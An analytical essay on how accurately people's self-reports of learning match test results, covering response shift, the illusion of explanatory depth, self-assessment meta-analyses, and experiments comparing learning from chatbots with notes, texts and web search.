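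Conway and Ross showed in 1984 how the opposite assumption affects reports of learning. They randomly assigned students to a study skills course or a waiting list. All the students rated their skills at the start and later tried to recall those ratings. Those who had taken the course recalled their ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve grades, but its students could sincerely say they had improved because they remembered starting from a lower level.

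In the notation above, $b$ was negative. A user can make the same mistake about a chatbot if she believes that half an hour of patient explanation must have taught her something. If she believes that chatbots make people lazy, she may make the opposite mistake and decide that she already knew most of what the chatbot explained.

### When the yardstick moves

A researcher can avoid relying on memory by asking for ratings before and after the conversation. But learning about a subject also changes a person's idea of what there is to know.

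Suppose a student has read a few news articles about CRISPR and rates her understanding at 5 out of 10. She then spends half an hour learning about guide RNA, DNA repair and cuts in the wrong place. She understands much more, but she has also discovered how much molecular biology the subject involves, so she gives herself a 5 again. Subtracting the first rating from the second gives a gain of zero, but by her new standard, her earlier understanding deserved a 2. George Howard and colleagues, who evaluated training courses in the 1970s, called this change of standard "response shift".

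Their remedy was the retrospective pretest. After the conversation, the researcher asks the student how much she understands now, and then how much she understood before. She would answer 5 and 2, a gain of 3, judging both by the same standard. The method also takes only one session, so nobody drops out between the two ratings, and no earlier question alerts people that the researcher expects a rise.

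A retrospective pretest depends on people's memory of how much they used to know. In the study-skills course, Conway and Ross found that those memories shifted to fit the improvement people expected. Asking for "now" and "before" ratings side by side also makes it obvious which number should be higher. The same gain of 3 could mean that the student learned a lot and now sees how little she knew, or that she learned nothing and rated her earlier knowledge too low.

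Testing her before and after can help distinguish a change in how she rates herself from a faulty memory of where she started. If her score went up while her ordinary ratings stayed at 5, her standard for rating herself probably changed, and the retrospective gain is closer to the truth. If her score stayed flat, she probably misremembered her starting level. Where testing everyone is too expensive, a researcher could test a random part of the sample and see which kind of rating matches the scores better.

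Even if the student remembered perfectly, the retrospective pretest would not measure the chatbot's effect. She would be comparing herself with how she was half an hour earlier, but the chatbot's effect is the difference between what she learned and what she would have learned in that half hour by other means. If a textbook would have taken her from 2 to 4, only one point of her 3-point gain is due to the chatbot.

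### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be wrong about what they currently understand. Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects such as zips and can openers, using a procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

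People believed they could explain how a zip works until they had to do it, and then they rated their own understanding lower. This overestimate, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia notices immediately that no name comes to mind, but the gaps in a half-understood mechanism are less obvious.

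One explanation is that people are again answering an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that a person trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" without wanting to hear about radio waves. When a researcher asks how well she understands the speaker, she may rate how well she can use it. Similarly, a student who knows what CRISPR is for may rate herself highly on understanding how it works.

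However, part of the fall in the ratings may have nothing to do with people discovering gaps in their understanding. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the devices people hadn't explained, so trying to explain a zip made them less sure that they understood helicopters. In a third experiment, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of the others even when the topics were as different as zips, snow and trade with China.

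Their second experiment added a group that typed out a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Its ratings fell about half as much as those of the people who explained something. Simply answering a second time seems to make people more modest. Meyers and colleagues also considered whether people had changed their idea of what "understanding" means between the two ratings, which is close to Howard's response shift. They rewrote the instructions to say that understanding meant being able to explain the causal chain, and the ratings still fell. This makes such a change less likely to be the whole explanation, though they don't rule it out.

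A person's rating of her own knowledge changes after she tries to explain how a zip works, even though her knowledge stays the same apart from what she reads from the expert. So if one study asks for ratings before a written test and another asks after it, participants with identical knowledge may give different ratings. A comparison between a chatbot and a textbook should therefore ask both groups for the rating at the same point. If a researcher asked only the chatbot users for a written explanation, the chatbot would look worse than it is.

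### Mistaking access and ease for understanding

The illusion gets stronger when someone else's knowledge is available. Brown University (2016) describes experiments in which people read short descriptions of phenomena and were told whether scientists understood them. In the last experiment, with 257 volunteers, the researchers included little detail in the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. People still rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10 against 1.90). The difference is small, but the readers had learned nothing that could justify it.

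Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found a similar effect for the internet. In nine experiments, they compared how people rated their own knowledge when they had searched online for explanations and when they hadn't. Searching raised the ratings even for questions unrelated to the ones people had looked up, so what they had just read can't explain the increase. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

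Later work has supported the effect and narrowed it. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who were given the same explanations to read, so the text alone does not explain the effect. But *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments on explanations, translations and word searches, concludes that searching does not always inflate confidence and that the effect depends on the cues people encounter while searching.

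Ease is probably one of these cues. People can't directly measure what they know, so they judge it by signs such as how quickly an answer comes or how smoothly a page reads. This usually works well enough because people read more easily about things they know, but it fails when the ease comes from something else, such as a good writer or a fast search engine. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi (2023) varied how smoothly people could retrieve answers online and found that easier retrieval made them more confident in what they themselves knew.

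Clear explanations make it hard for learners to judge how much they have understood. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners who understand what they can observe of a phenomenon tend to assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it. To follow an explanation, a student only has to recognise that each step makes sense. She can do this without finding out whether she could produce the steps in order from memory, as she would need to do to explain the mechanism herself. Jargon makes the problem worse, because technical terms can make even a circular explanation seem satisfying.

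Chatbots supply most of these cues at once. They answer in seconds, write fluently, and seem to know the subject. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier. The experiments on search make this prediction plausible, but a conversation differs from a search, since a chatbot can ask the user to explain something back.

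None of the people in these experiments needed to hide anything, so anonymity and neutral wording would have done little to correct their ratings. To make self-ratings more accurate, a researcher has to give people some evidence of how well they understand the subject, for example by having them explain how guide RNA works before they rate themselves, or by showing them a good explanation to compare with their own. Both methods more or less test people, so the researcher might as well score their explanations.

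## How well did reports of learning match tests before chatbots?

Schools and employers asked people how much they had learned long before chatbots existed, and researchers often had test scores to compare with the answers. Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues (2010) pooled many of these comparisons in a meta-analysis, *Self-Assessment of Knowledge*. According to a commentary of the same title by Armstrong and Fukami, the meta-analysis covered 166 studies and 41,237 learners, three quarters of them university students and most of the rest employees.

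People's ratings of their own knowledge correlated moderately with what they had learned, and more strongly with their motivation and their satisfaction with the course. *A meta-analytical review of the effects of self-assessment and peer-assessment interventions* (Yan, Lao and colleagues, 2026) gives average correlations of .34 for learning and .59 for motivation. So the ratings reflected how people felt about a course more than what they learned from it. Yet Sitzmann and colleagues found that nearly a third of evaluation studies had treated such ratings as evidence of learning.

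The contrast between .34 and .59 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because motivation and satisfaction are usually self-reported too, often in the same questionnaire. Students who give every item the same rating will make any two ratings look related. This casts doubt only on the .59, not on the .34 correlation with learning.

The journal also printed responses to the meta-analysis. Armstrong and Fukami accepted its main result but argued that if learning is painful, people who learn more may even rate their learning lower. Their support for this claim is weak (a theory of how personality develops, and Native American teachings about growth), and the pooled correlation in the meta-analysis is positive. Their practical advice, to combine several measures of learning, doesn't depend on this claim. Brown, Sitzmann and Bauer (2010), in *Self-Assessment One More Time*, answered the criticisms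 and listed questions that need more research.

### What a correlation of .3 says about one person

Other fields give similar figures. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's opinions of their abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgements, and found an average correlation of .29. The correlations ranged from .09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's eyes whether they are lying, to .63 for language skills, and all except the one for language were .39 or lower. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* (Li and Zhang, 2021), a later and much larger meta-analysis of language learners, found a lower correlation of .466 across 67 studies and more than 68,500 people. *How smart do you think you are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2012) found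 a correlation of .33 for people's estimates of their own cognitive ability.

| Meta-analysis | What people rated | Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated of two people also scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zell and Krizan | Abilities of many kinds | .29 | 59% |
| Freund and Kasten | Cognitive ability | .33 | 61% |
| Sitzmann and colleagues | Knowledge after a course | .34 | 61% |
| Li and Zhang | Language skills | .466 | 65% |

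The last column follows from the correlations if ratings and scores both have bell-shaped distributions. If one of two students leaving a course rates her knowledge higher than the other rates hers, she will get the better mark about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

Predicting an actual score from a self-rating is just as hard. Suppose scores on a test average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of students get between 45 and 75. One student's rating of her own knowledge is one standard deviation above the average rating, higher than about 84 percent of the class. With a correlation of .34, the best guess for her score is 65, and about two thirds of the students who gave that rating will get between 51 and 79. Knowing her rating moves the guess by five points and narrows the range from 30 points to 28.

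Unreliable tests partly explain why the correlation is weak. Zell and Krizan list the meta-analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues at .27, and the .34 may already include a correction for measurement error. Across ten meta-analyses that reported both corrected and uncorrected correlations, the correction raised the average only from .27 to .35.

Individual studies also differ more than an average shows. Ward et al. describe an earlier review in which the correlations ranged from −.05 to .82. A researcher who finds a correlation of .6 in one course therefore can't assume that the same question will work in the next.

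### Reported and measured growth at college

Most of these studies compared how much people thought they knew with how much they did know. Self-reports can match knowledge more easily than they can match learning. A student who already knows the subject before a course can rate her knowledge highly and score well on the test without having learned anything. Her answers raise the correlation but don't show whether she can judge her own progress. Consistent with this, Sitzmann and colleagues found that self-reports matched tests more closely when learners reported their current knowledge than when they reported how much they had gained.

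Colleges in the United States have often asked students how much they have learned, partly because asking is cheap. In the 1990s, experts planning a national assessment of what college students learn expected the tests to take years and cost a great deal, and recommended students' own reports as a substitute.

Researchers can check self-reported learning by testing students when they arrive and again later, then comparing the change in their scores with what they say they gained. Bowman (2010) did this with first-year students in *Can 1st-Year College Students Accurately Report Their Learning and Development?* and found that correlations between reported and measured gains were small or virtually zero across several kinds of outcome. Noise must explain some of this, since a measured gain contains the errors of two tests. But Bowman also found that the predictors of growth differed depending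 on whether growth was reported or measured.

First-year students may be an unfair sample because they have had only a few months to change. Bowman went on to study seniors. More than 2,200 students at 17 colleges took critical thinking tests in 2006 and again in 2010, according to The Cavalier Daily (2011), a student newspaper. In *Validity of College Self-Reported Gains at Diverse Institutions* (2011), Bowman found that reports worked better at some types of college, but not enough to support using reported gains as a measure of growth. In *Understanding and Addressing the Challenges of Assessing College Student Growth*, an overview for college staff, Bowman writes that self-reported gains measure learning very poorly, though they are somewhat more valid in some circumstances.

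Some of the error comes from how people tend to answer survey questions. Bowman and Hill (2011), in *Measuring how college affects students*, conclude that social desirability and a general tendency to report gains strongly influence first-year students' answers. A student with that tendency will claim progress in writing, mathematics and leadership, whatever she studied. Research on anonymous surveys would predict a smaller role for social desirability, but perhaps it matters more here because the desirable answer to "How much have you grown at college?" is so obvious.

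An even harsher hypothesis is that people's ratings of their own competence are nothing but random noise. Improve with Metacognition's *Self-assessment and the Affective Quality of Metacognition* links this hypothesis to the website of Stephen Porter, another researcher who has studied these surveys. The meta-analyses rule it out for ratings of present knowledge, since noise would not correlate with tests at .3. The hypothesis is much harder to dismiss for reported gains, where Bowman found correlations near zero.

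Asking students what caused their growth doesn't seem to produce accurate answers either. Bowman and Seifert, in *Can College Students Accurately Assess What Affects Their Learning and Development?*, followed over 3,000 students and found them fairly inaccurate about how their experiences with teachers and other students had affected them. Users make the same kind of judgment when they answer "Did the chatbot help you learn?"

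### Can averages rescue the reports?

Colleges mostly want to know how a whole class or campus is doing, and students' own reports are arguably accurate enough for that. If each report is off by about 20 points in a random direction, the average for 400 students is off by only about one point.

Comparing colleges this way, though, only works if their students exaggerate to the same degree. Averages can also look right even when students don't know how much they have learned. Engineering students would probably report more progress in mathematics than history students would, and they would be correct, but they could work that out from their timetables.

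A better check is to teach people by two methods, test them, and see whether, on average, they report learning more from the method that led to higher scores. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, did this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course between two rooms for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one room had a polished lecture in which the instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the answers. The other room had an active class, in which students tried the same problems in small groups before seeing the same solutions. For the second class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods, so every student had both.

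At the end of each class, students rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The person who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials, and the instructors hadn't seen the tests. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. The feeling score also included enjoyment and opinions of the instructor, but using only the statement about learning gave virtually the same result.

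This is worse than a weak correlation, because the reports ranked the methods in the opposite order from the tests. Surveying more students would only have made the department more confident in the less effective method.

A correlation could easily hide the problem, as in the invented example of chatting and reading. Suppose students' feelings and scores had correlated at .30 within each type of class, which is about the average in the meta-analyses. Combining the two types would have lowered the correlation only to about .22.

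Deslauriers and colleagues explain the reversal mainly by fluency, the feeling of ease that also misleads people who search online. In their account, students mistake the ease of following a smooth lecture for learning and take their struggle with a problem as a sign that they aren't learning. Students who rated the instructor as more effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers took that rating into account, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed. But students who feel they learned a lot may rate the instructor highly for that reason, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the opinion of the instructor or the feeling of learning came first.

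The statistician Andrew Gelman offers another explanation in *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they’re learning less!* (2023). Students who struggle in class may be discovering how much they don't know, rather than mistaking effort for poor learning, and Gelman thinks that could be good for them. In that case, some students gave low ratings because they judged themselves by a stricter standard, like the student whose rating of her CRISPR knowledge stayed at 5 while her knowledge grew. Under either explanation, the survey is misleading for someone choosing between teaching methods. Gelman also objects that the article generalises too far from Harvard physics classes.

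A trial in a medical school supports that last objection. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, used nearly the same design and the same four statements about the feeling of learning with 146 second-year students. After active sessions, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test than after passive ones, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. In this trial, students on average reported learning more from the method that produced higher test scores.

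However, the reports were right mainly because of the weaker students. Among students in the bottom half by earlier grades, active sessions raised test scores by about 0.48 standard deviations. In the top half, active sessions raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 standard deviations but raised test scores by only 0.05, which could easily be chance.

In the active sessions, the physics students had to solve problems they didn't yet know how to solve, while the medical students had a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question before the instructor explained the answer. Most people would find the medical students' session more pleasant. If reports of learning partly measure enjoyment, as the meta-analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues suggests, they will favour the method students like more, whether or not it teaches them more.

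### What made reports more accurate

People's self-ratings match their performance more closely when the question is specific. In seven meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan compared, ratings of a specific ability correlated with performance at .28 and global ratings at .18. Someone asked whether she is athletic can think of her best sport, but a question about shooting free throws leaves her less room to choose. Improve with Metacognition recommends statements that begin "I can…" and name a definite challenge, and rejects "I understand science" as too vague. By that standard, "I can explain how guide RNA leads Cas9 to its target" is a better item than "I understand gene editing". Li and Zhang found that the match also depended on whether learners had criteria for judging themselves, and on the kind of criteria they had.

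Freund and Kasten found that people estimated their cognitive ability more accurately when they compared themselves with a clearly specified group. If students are asked only to rate their knowledge from 0 to 10, one may compare herself with her friends and another with professional biologists, so they can give the same number while knowing very different amounts. Asking both to compare themselves with other first-year biology students gives them the same standard, though it shows only where they stand in that group and not how much they know.

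The correlations also varied with the kind of task. Zell and Krizan report .32 for simple tasks and .20 for complex ones, and .32 for familiar tasks and .26 for unfamiliar ones. Each pair of figures comes from only two meta-analyses, and nobody tested whether the differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, people should rate themselves least accurately on tasks that are both complex and unfamiliar, such as explaining a complicated subject they first encountered that day.

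Taking the test first makes little difference to how well people's self-ratings match their scores. The average correlation was .27 when people rated themselves before the task and .29 when they did so afterwards, and Li and Zhang also found no significant effect of the order. Zell and Krizan suggest that people's opinions of themselves affect how they experience a test, so that someone with a low opinion of her ability finds the same test harder. These results are consistent with the finding that people rate themselves lower after trying to explain how a zip works, because the correlation stays the same if everyone lowers their rating equally.

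Practice and feedback seem more useful. Sitzmann and colleagues found that self-assessments matched tests most closely under conditions such as when learners practised rating themselves and were told how accurate they had been, and Li and Zhang found that training affected the match in language learning. Even then, people's ratings were more closely related to their motivation than to their learning. One round of feedback may also be too little. In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, automated feedback on a knowledge test changed student teachers' confidence in their abilities but did not make their self-assessments more accurate.

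## Do users' reports agree with tests after they learn from a chatbot?

In several experiments, researchers have asked chatbot users how much they learned and also tested them afterwards without help. People often summarise the results by saying that AI makes students think they have learned more than they have. This can mean that students' ratings are too high on average, that the ratings are unrelated to test scores, or that students give higher ratings to the method that taught them less. None of the experiments clearly shows all three.

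### Are the ratings too high?

Researchers can avoid converting ratings into marks by comparing students who learned the same amount with and without a chatbot. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, did this with 176 students in two laboratory experiments at a German university. The students took a 20-question test of programming in Python, which was new to most of them, then spent 45 minutes on short lessons with exercises. A randomly chosen group could ask ChatGPT for help during the lessons. Everyone then took a second test on the same topics without ChatGPT and earned one euro for each correct answer. Right after that test, they rated their learning progress on a five-point scale.

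The students with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 correct answers in the first experiment and 5.0 in the second, compared with 4.8 and 4.2 for the students without it. Chance could easily explain both differences. But when Lehmann and colleagues adjusted for how much each student had improved, those with ChatGPT rated their learning 0.34 points higher. Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.154 points higher, so having ChatGPT raised the ratings about as much as two more correct answers would have.

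The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the p-value was 0.044 and the analysis was exploratory. The adjustment for improvement is also incomplete. The difference between two 20-question tests is a noisy measure of learning, and the noise makes ratings look less sensitive to learning than they are. If learning enough to answer one more question actually raises a rating by 0.25 points instead of 0.154, the ChatGPT users' lead of about 0.7 questions would explain another 0.07 points of the difference in ratings, leaving about 0.27.

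Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students with access to a chatbot overestimate their learning, but their comparison shows only that these students rate their learning more highly than equally successful students without a chatbot do. The ChatGPT users may have been about right, and the others may have rated their learning too low, like the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment who underestimated their later test scores. Either way, the ratings would mislead someone using them to choose between a chatbot and ordinary study.

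Researchers can also compare how well people think they can explain something with how they rate the explanation they then write. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, did this at the University of Chile with 102 students and four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations that the researchers had prepared. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group got nothing to read. Everyone rated on a seven-point scale how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and then rated it.

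Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who had read the same texts and 0.90 points more than among students who had read nothing. The true value of the 0.54-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to a full point.

The chatbot group also wrote worse explanations. Two specialists gave these explanations an average of 2.47 out of 4, compared with 2.75 for those by students who had read the texts directly, according to *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, a November 2026 report in the Argentine newspaper El Día. The chatbot group's explanations were about a quarter shorter, at 43.8 words against 59.6. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* likewise reports that the group's explanations were less accurate.

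Some of the fall in the ratings may come from the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found when people try to explain something. But all three groups in Chile wrote explanations, so it should have lowered their ratings about equally. It doesn't explain why the chatbot group's ratings fell further.

A difference in effort might explain the larger fall in ratings. The first question was about the explanation students could give, and the second was about the one they gave. A student who understands zips but doesn't want to write more than two sentences can truthfully answer 6 to the first question and 4 to the second. If using a chatbot made students less willing to write, they would write shorter explanations, get lower marks and lower their ratings more, even if their first ratings were accurate. Paying students for good explanations would help separate the effects of effort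 and overconfidence.

### Do the people who report more also learn more?

In the Python experiments, students' ratings of their own learning agreed with their test results. On average, a student who improved by ten more questions than another would have rated her learning about 1.5 points higher on the five-point scale, a relationship far too strong to be chance. Although the ratings were biased in favour of ChatGPT, a researcher could have used them to identify the students who had learned most, at least among those who had studied in the same way.

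The conditions favoured agreement, though, because students gave the rating just after a test in which a message had confirmed each correct answer. They may have been reporting how the test went, so the rating is weak evidence that they could have sensed their progress without the test.

Students' ratings of how much they had learned also seem to partly reflect what they already knew. Suppose two students both improved by five questions, one starting from zero and the other from six. If they rated only their improvement, they would give the same rating. If they rated only what they knew at the end, each question the second student could already answer would add 0.154 points to her rating, as much as a newly learned one. The estimate was 0.083 points, about halfway between zero and 0.154. Errors in the first test would produce some of this pattern, but it is also consistent with response substitution,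 in which students partly answer "How much do you know?" when asked how much they have learned.

A study from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea seems at first to show the opposite, that students who learned less reported learning more. Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, a press release, describes an experiment in which 88 university students worked on high-school-level questions. Illingworth's *You Did Not Learn That With AI* (2026) adds that the study appeared in *Interactive Learning Environments* in June 2026. The researchers, Somi Joo, Changjun Lee and Daeho Lee, divided the work into three stages (understanding a concept, solving problems and reviewing the answers) and randomly assigned students to use GPT-4o at one of them.

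Students who used the AI to solve problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept. But within the problem-solving group, students who usually depended heavily on AI tended to score lower, even though they reported learning more and being more satisfied.

It is tempting to infer that the students with the highest ratings had the lowest scores, but this doesn't follow. Suppose, as an invented example, that dependence on AI correlates at −.3 with test scores and at +.3 with perceived learning. The correlation between perceived learning and test scores could then be anything from −1 to about .82, because:

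$$r_{RS} = r_{DR}\,r_{DS} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{DR}^2)(1-r_{DS}^2)} = -0.09 \pm 0.91$$

Here $D$ is dependence, $R$ is the rating and $S$ is the score, and the two signs give the limits. Many students who weren't very dependent on AI may have rated themselves accurately, which would leave a substantial positive correlation between ratings and scores across the group.

Illingworth argues that the tool causes the false confidence. The experiment can't show this, because the researchers assigned students to a stage of the work, not to a level of dependence on AI. Weaker students may depend on AI more because they find the problems harder, and students who like it may both use it more and rate it more highly. The problem-solving group was also small, probably about thirty students, since the 88 participants were spread over three stages.

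The Korean study shows that one group of users can give higher ratings than another but have lower scores. A company that surveyed its heaviest users could therefore be wrong to take their high ratings as proof that frequent use helps people learn. However, these two studies don't show that ratings are unrelated to learning.

### Do ratings favour the method that taught more?

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues ran an experiment in seven English secondary schools in 2024, reported in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*. The analysis includes 344 of the 405 pupils who took part, who were aged 14 and 15. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They studied one passage with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models. For the other, 184 pupils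 took notes without the chatbot and 160 took notes while using it. Three days later, they took a test that nobody had told them to expect, with 22 questions on each passage.

Pupils remembered more after taking notes than after using the chatbot alone. They averaged 10.80 out of 20 compared with 8.83 on questions about facts in the passage. On comprehension questions, which required them to connect or infer information, they averaged 4.89 out of 12 compared with 4.00. They also recalled more of the passage when asked to write down whatever they remembered.

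Right after studying each passage, the pupils had rated the experience on five-point scales. They rated the chatbot 0.41 points more helpful than note-taking for understanding and learning the text, even though it led to lower test scores, and 0.68 points more enjoyable. When they rated how well they had done the task, the average difference between the methods was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.14), so that question alone would have suggested that the methods worked equally well.

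Pupils' preferences were also more mixed than Kreijkes and colleagues suggest when they write that most students preferred the chatbot. In the group that compared the chatbot with notes, 42 percent preferred the chatbot, 27 percent preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or weren't sure. In the other group, half preferred to combine notes with the chatbot and 16 percent preferred the chatbot alone. These pupils scored slightly higher on facts and comprehension with the combination, so their preferences favoured the better method, but their ratings of helpfulness and performance hardly differed between the two methods.

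*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils, found that using a chatbot could harm pupils' learning without their noticing. Some pupils practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, whose instructions included safeguards to protect learning. Compared with pupils without AI, those using GPT Base had practice grades 48 percent higher, and those using GPT Tutor 127 percent higher. When the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this loss.

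PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base users felt they had learned as much as their classmates, while GPT Tutor users thought they had performed significantly better. On average, both groups were too optimistic compared with pupils without AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers were too optimistic. But pupils' reports correctly favoured GPT Tutor over GPT Base. A school could therefore have chosen correctly between the two chatbots by asking pupils, but could not have relied on their answers to decide whether to use a chatbot at all.

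Pupils don't seem to have judged their learning from practice grades alone. If they had, GPT Base users would have thought they were well ahead of the pupils without AI. These users may have discounted their grades because the AI had done some of the work, but not by enough to notice that they had fallen behind.

Users sometimes rate the alternative more highly than the chatbot. Seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, summarised in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), compared chatbots with web search among 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* reports that the researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or ordinary search. Participants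 then wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned and, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, judged afterwards how much they had learned.

In an article quoted in Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad writes that chatbot users felt they had learned less than web search users and wrote advice that was shorter, less factual and more generic. The researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 people who didn't know which tool the writers had used. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these readers found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The difference remained in experiments where both tools presented the same facts. Self-reports and behaviour agreed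 on which method was better, although news stories often mention these experiments alongside studies of false confidence.

The table compares the results. "Neither" means that the researchers found no clear difference.

| Comparison | Better score or written work | Higher self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or notes (England) | Notes | Chatbot for helpfulness, neither for performance |
| Chatbot or the same text (Chile) | Text | Chatbot, according to El Día |
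| GPT Base or no AI | No AI | Neither |
| GPT Tutor or no AI | Roughly equal | GPT Tutor |
| ChatGPT or no AI (Python) | Neither | ChatGPT |
| Chatbot or web search | Web search | Web search |

Only the first two comparisons show a reversal, and both are open to question. In England, the reversal appears in the ratings of helpfulness but not in those of performance. For Chile, El Día says that chatbot users were more confident before they wrote their explanations, but the larger fall in their ratings doesn't prove this. If both groups had started at 5, and the chatbot group had fallen to 3.5 and the other group to 4, the chatbot group would have had the larger fall even though it was never more confident. The small experiment by Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides also found a reversal, between versions of a chatbot.

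Some self-reports appear to contradict test scores because they measure something other than learning. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement than a control group that studied in traditional ways, but scored lower. They may have judged their engagement correctly, since people can be absorbed in a conversation and still remember little of it.

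### Flattery, ease and enjoyment

In the Python experiments, demand effects could explain the whole difference in ratings. Judging by the standard error, the 0.34-point difference was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That is between the shifts de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth produced by telling participants what the researchers expected and by openly asking them to respond a certain way as a favour. The students weren't told or asked anything like this, but with a chat window beside their exercises, they could easily have guessed what the study was about.

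A wish to please the researchers explains the other experiments less well. Pupils in England didn't say that they did better with the chatbot than with notes, GPT Base users didn't claim to have learned more than their classmates, and Melumad and Yun's participants rated the chatbot below web search. Unless these participants thought the researchers wanted the chatbot to do badly, demand effects can't have had much influence on their answers.

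Another common explanation is that learners mistake ease for understanding. English pupils said that using the chatbot was less difficult and took less effort than taking notes, which could explain why they thought it more helpful. But web search also takes more effort than asking a chatbot, and people who searched felt they had learned more. Learners can take ease as a sign that they have mastered something or that they haven't done much. An explanation that allows for both can account for any result, so researchers need to specify in advance when people will draw each conclusion.

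The timing of the ratings may explain part of this difference. In Melumad and Yun's study, people wrote their advice before rating how much they had learned, so chatbot users had already seen how little they had to say. In Chile, the chatbot group's ratings also fell most after students had written their explanations. In England, pupils rated the chatbot before trying to remember anything from the passage.

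Ease of reading can't explain the Chilean result, because both groups read the same explanations. But only the chatbot group asked for the explanations and knew that an AI had supplied them. Students may have higher expectations of an explanation from ChatGPT, or feel that they have taken part in producing an answer they asked for. Telling half the other group that ChatGPT wrote the text would help separate these possibilities. If their ratings then fell as far as the chatbot group's, the difference would probably come from knowing the source.

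Students' ratings of their learning might also reflect how much they liked the chatbot. In Korea, the students who depended heavily on AI gave higher ratings for both perceived learning and satisfaction, so the same attitude may lie behind both answers. The English pupils rated enjoyment separately, so they could say that the chatbot was fun without calling it helpful, and they still rated it as more helpful. But "helpful" can mean easy or quick to use as well as good for learning. Of the reasons pupils gave for preferring the chatbot to notes, 14 percent were about ease of use, 12 percent about speed, and fewer than 3 percent about help with remembering. Help with remembering made up 17.5 percent of the reasons given by pupils who preferred notes.

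These pupils seem to have understood fairly well what each method was good for. Someone who wants to follow a difficult passage now can reasonably find a chatbot more helpful, even if notes would help her more in a test three days later. The ratings mislead when a researcher takes "helpful" to mean "I will remember this".

### What the tests may have missed

Some of the disagreement could come from the tests. In 46 percent of their messages, pupils in England asked for background or more detail, such as "Why was America afraid of communism?" A pupil who asked that may have learned something about the Cold War, but the test covered only the passage. Kreijkes and colleagues therefore suggest that notes helped pupils master the set text while the chatbot let them explore beyond it. But the helpfulness question was about understanding and learning the text, so pupils who answered it literally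 would have ignored anything else they had learned.

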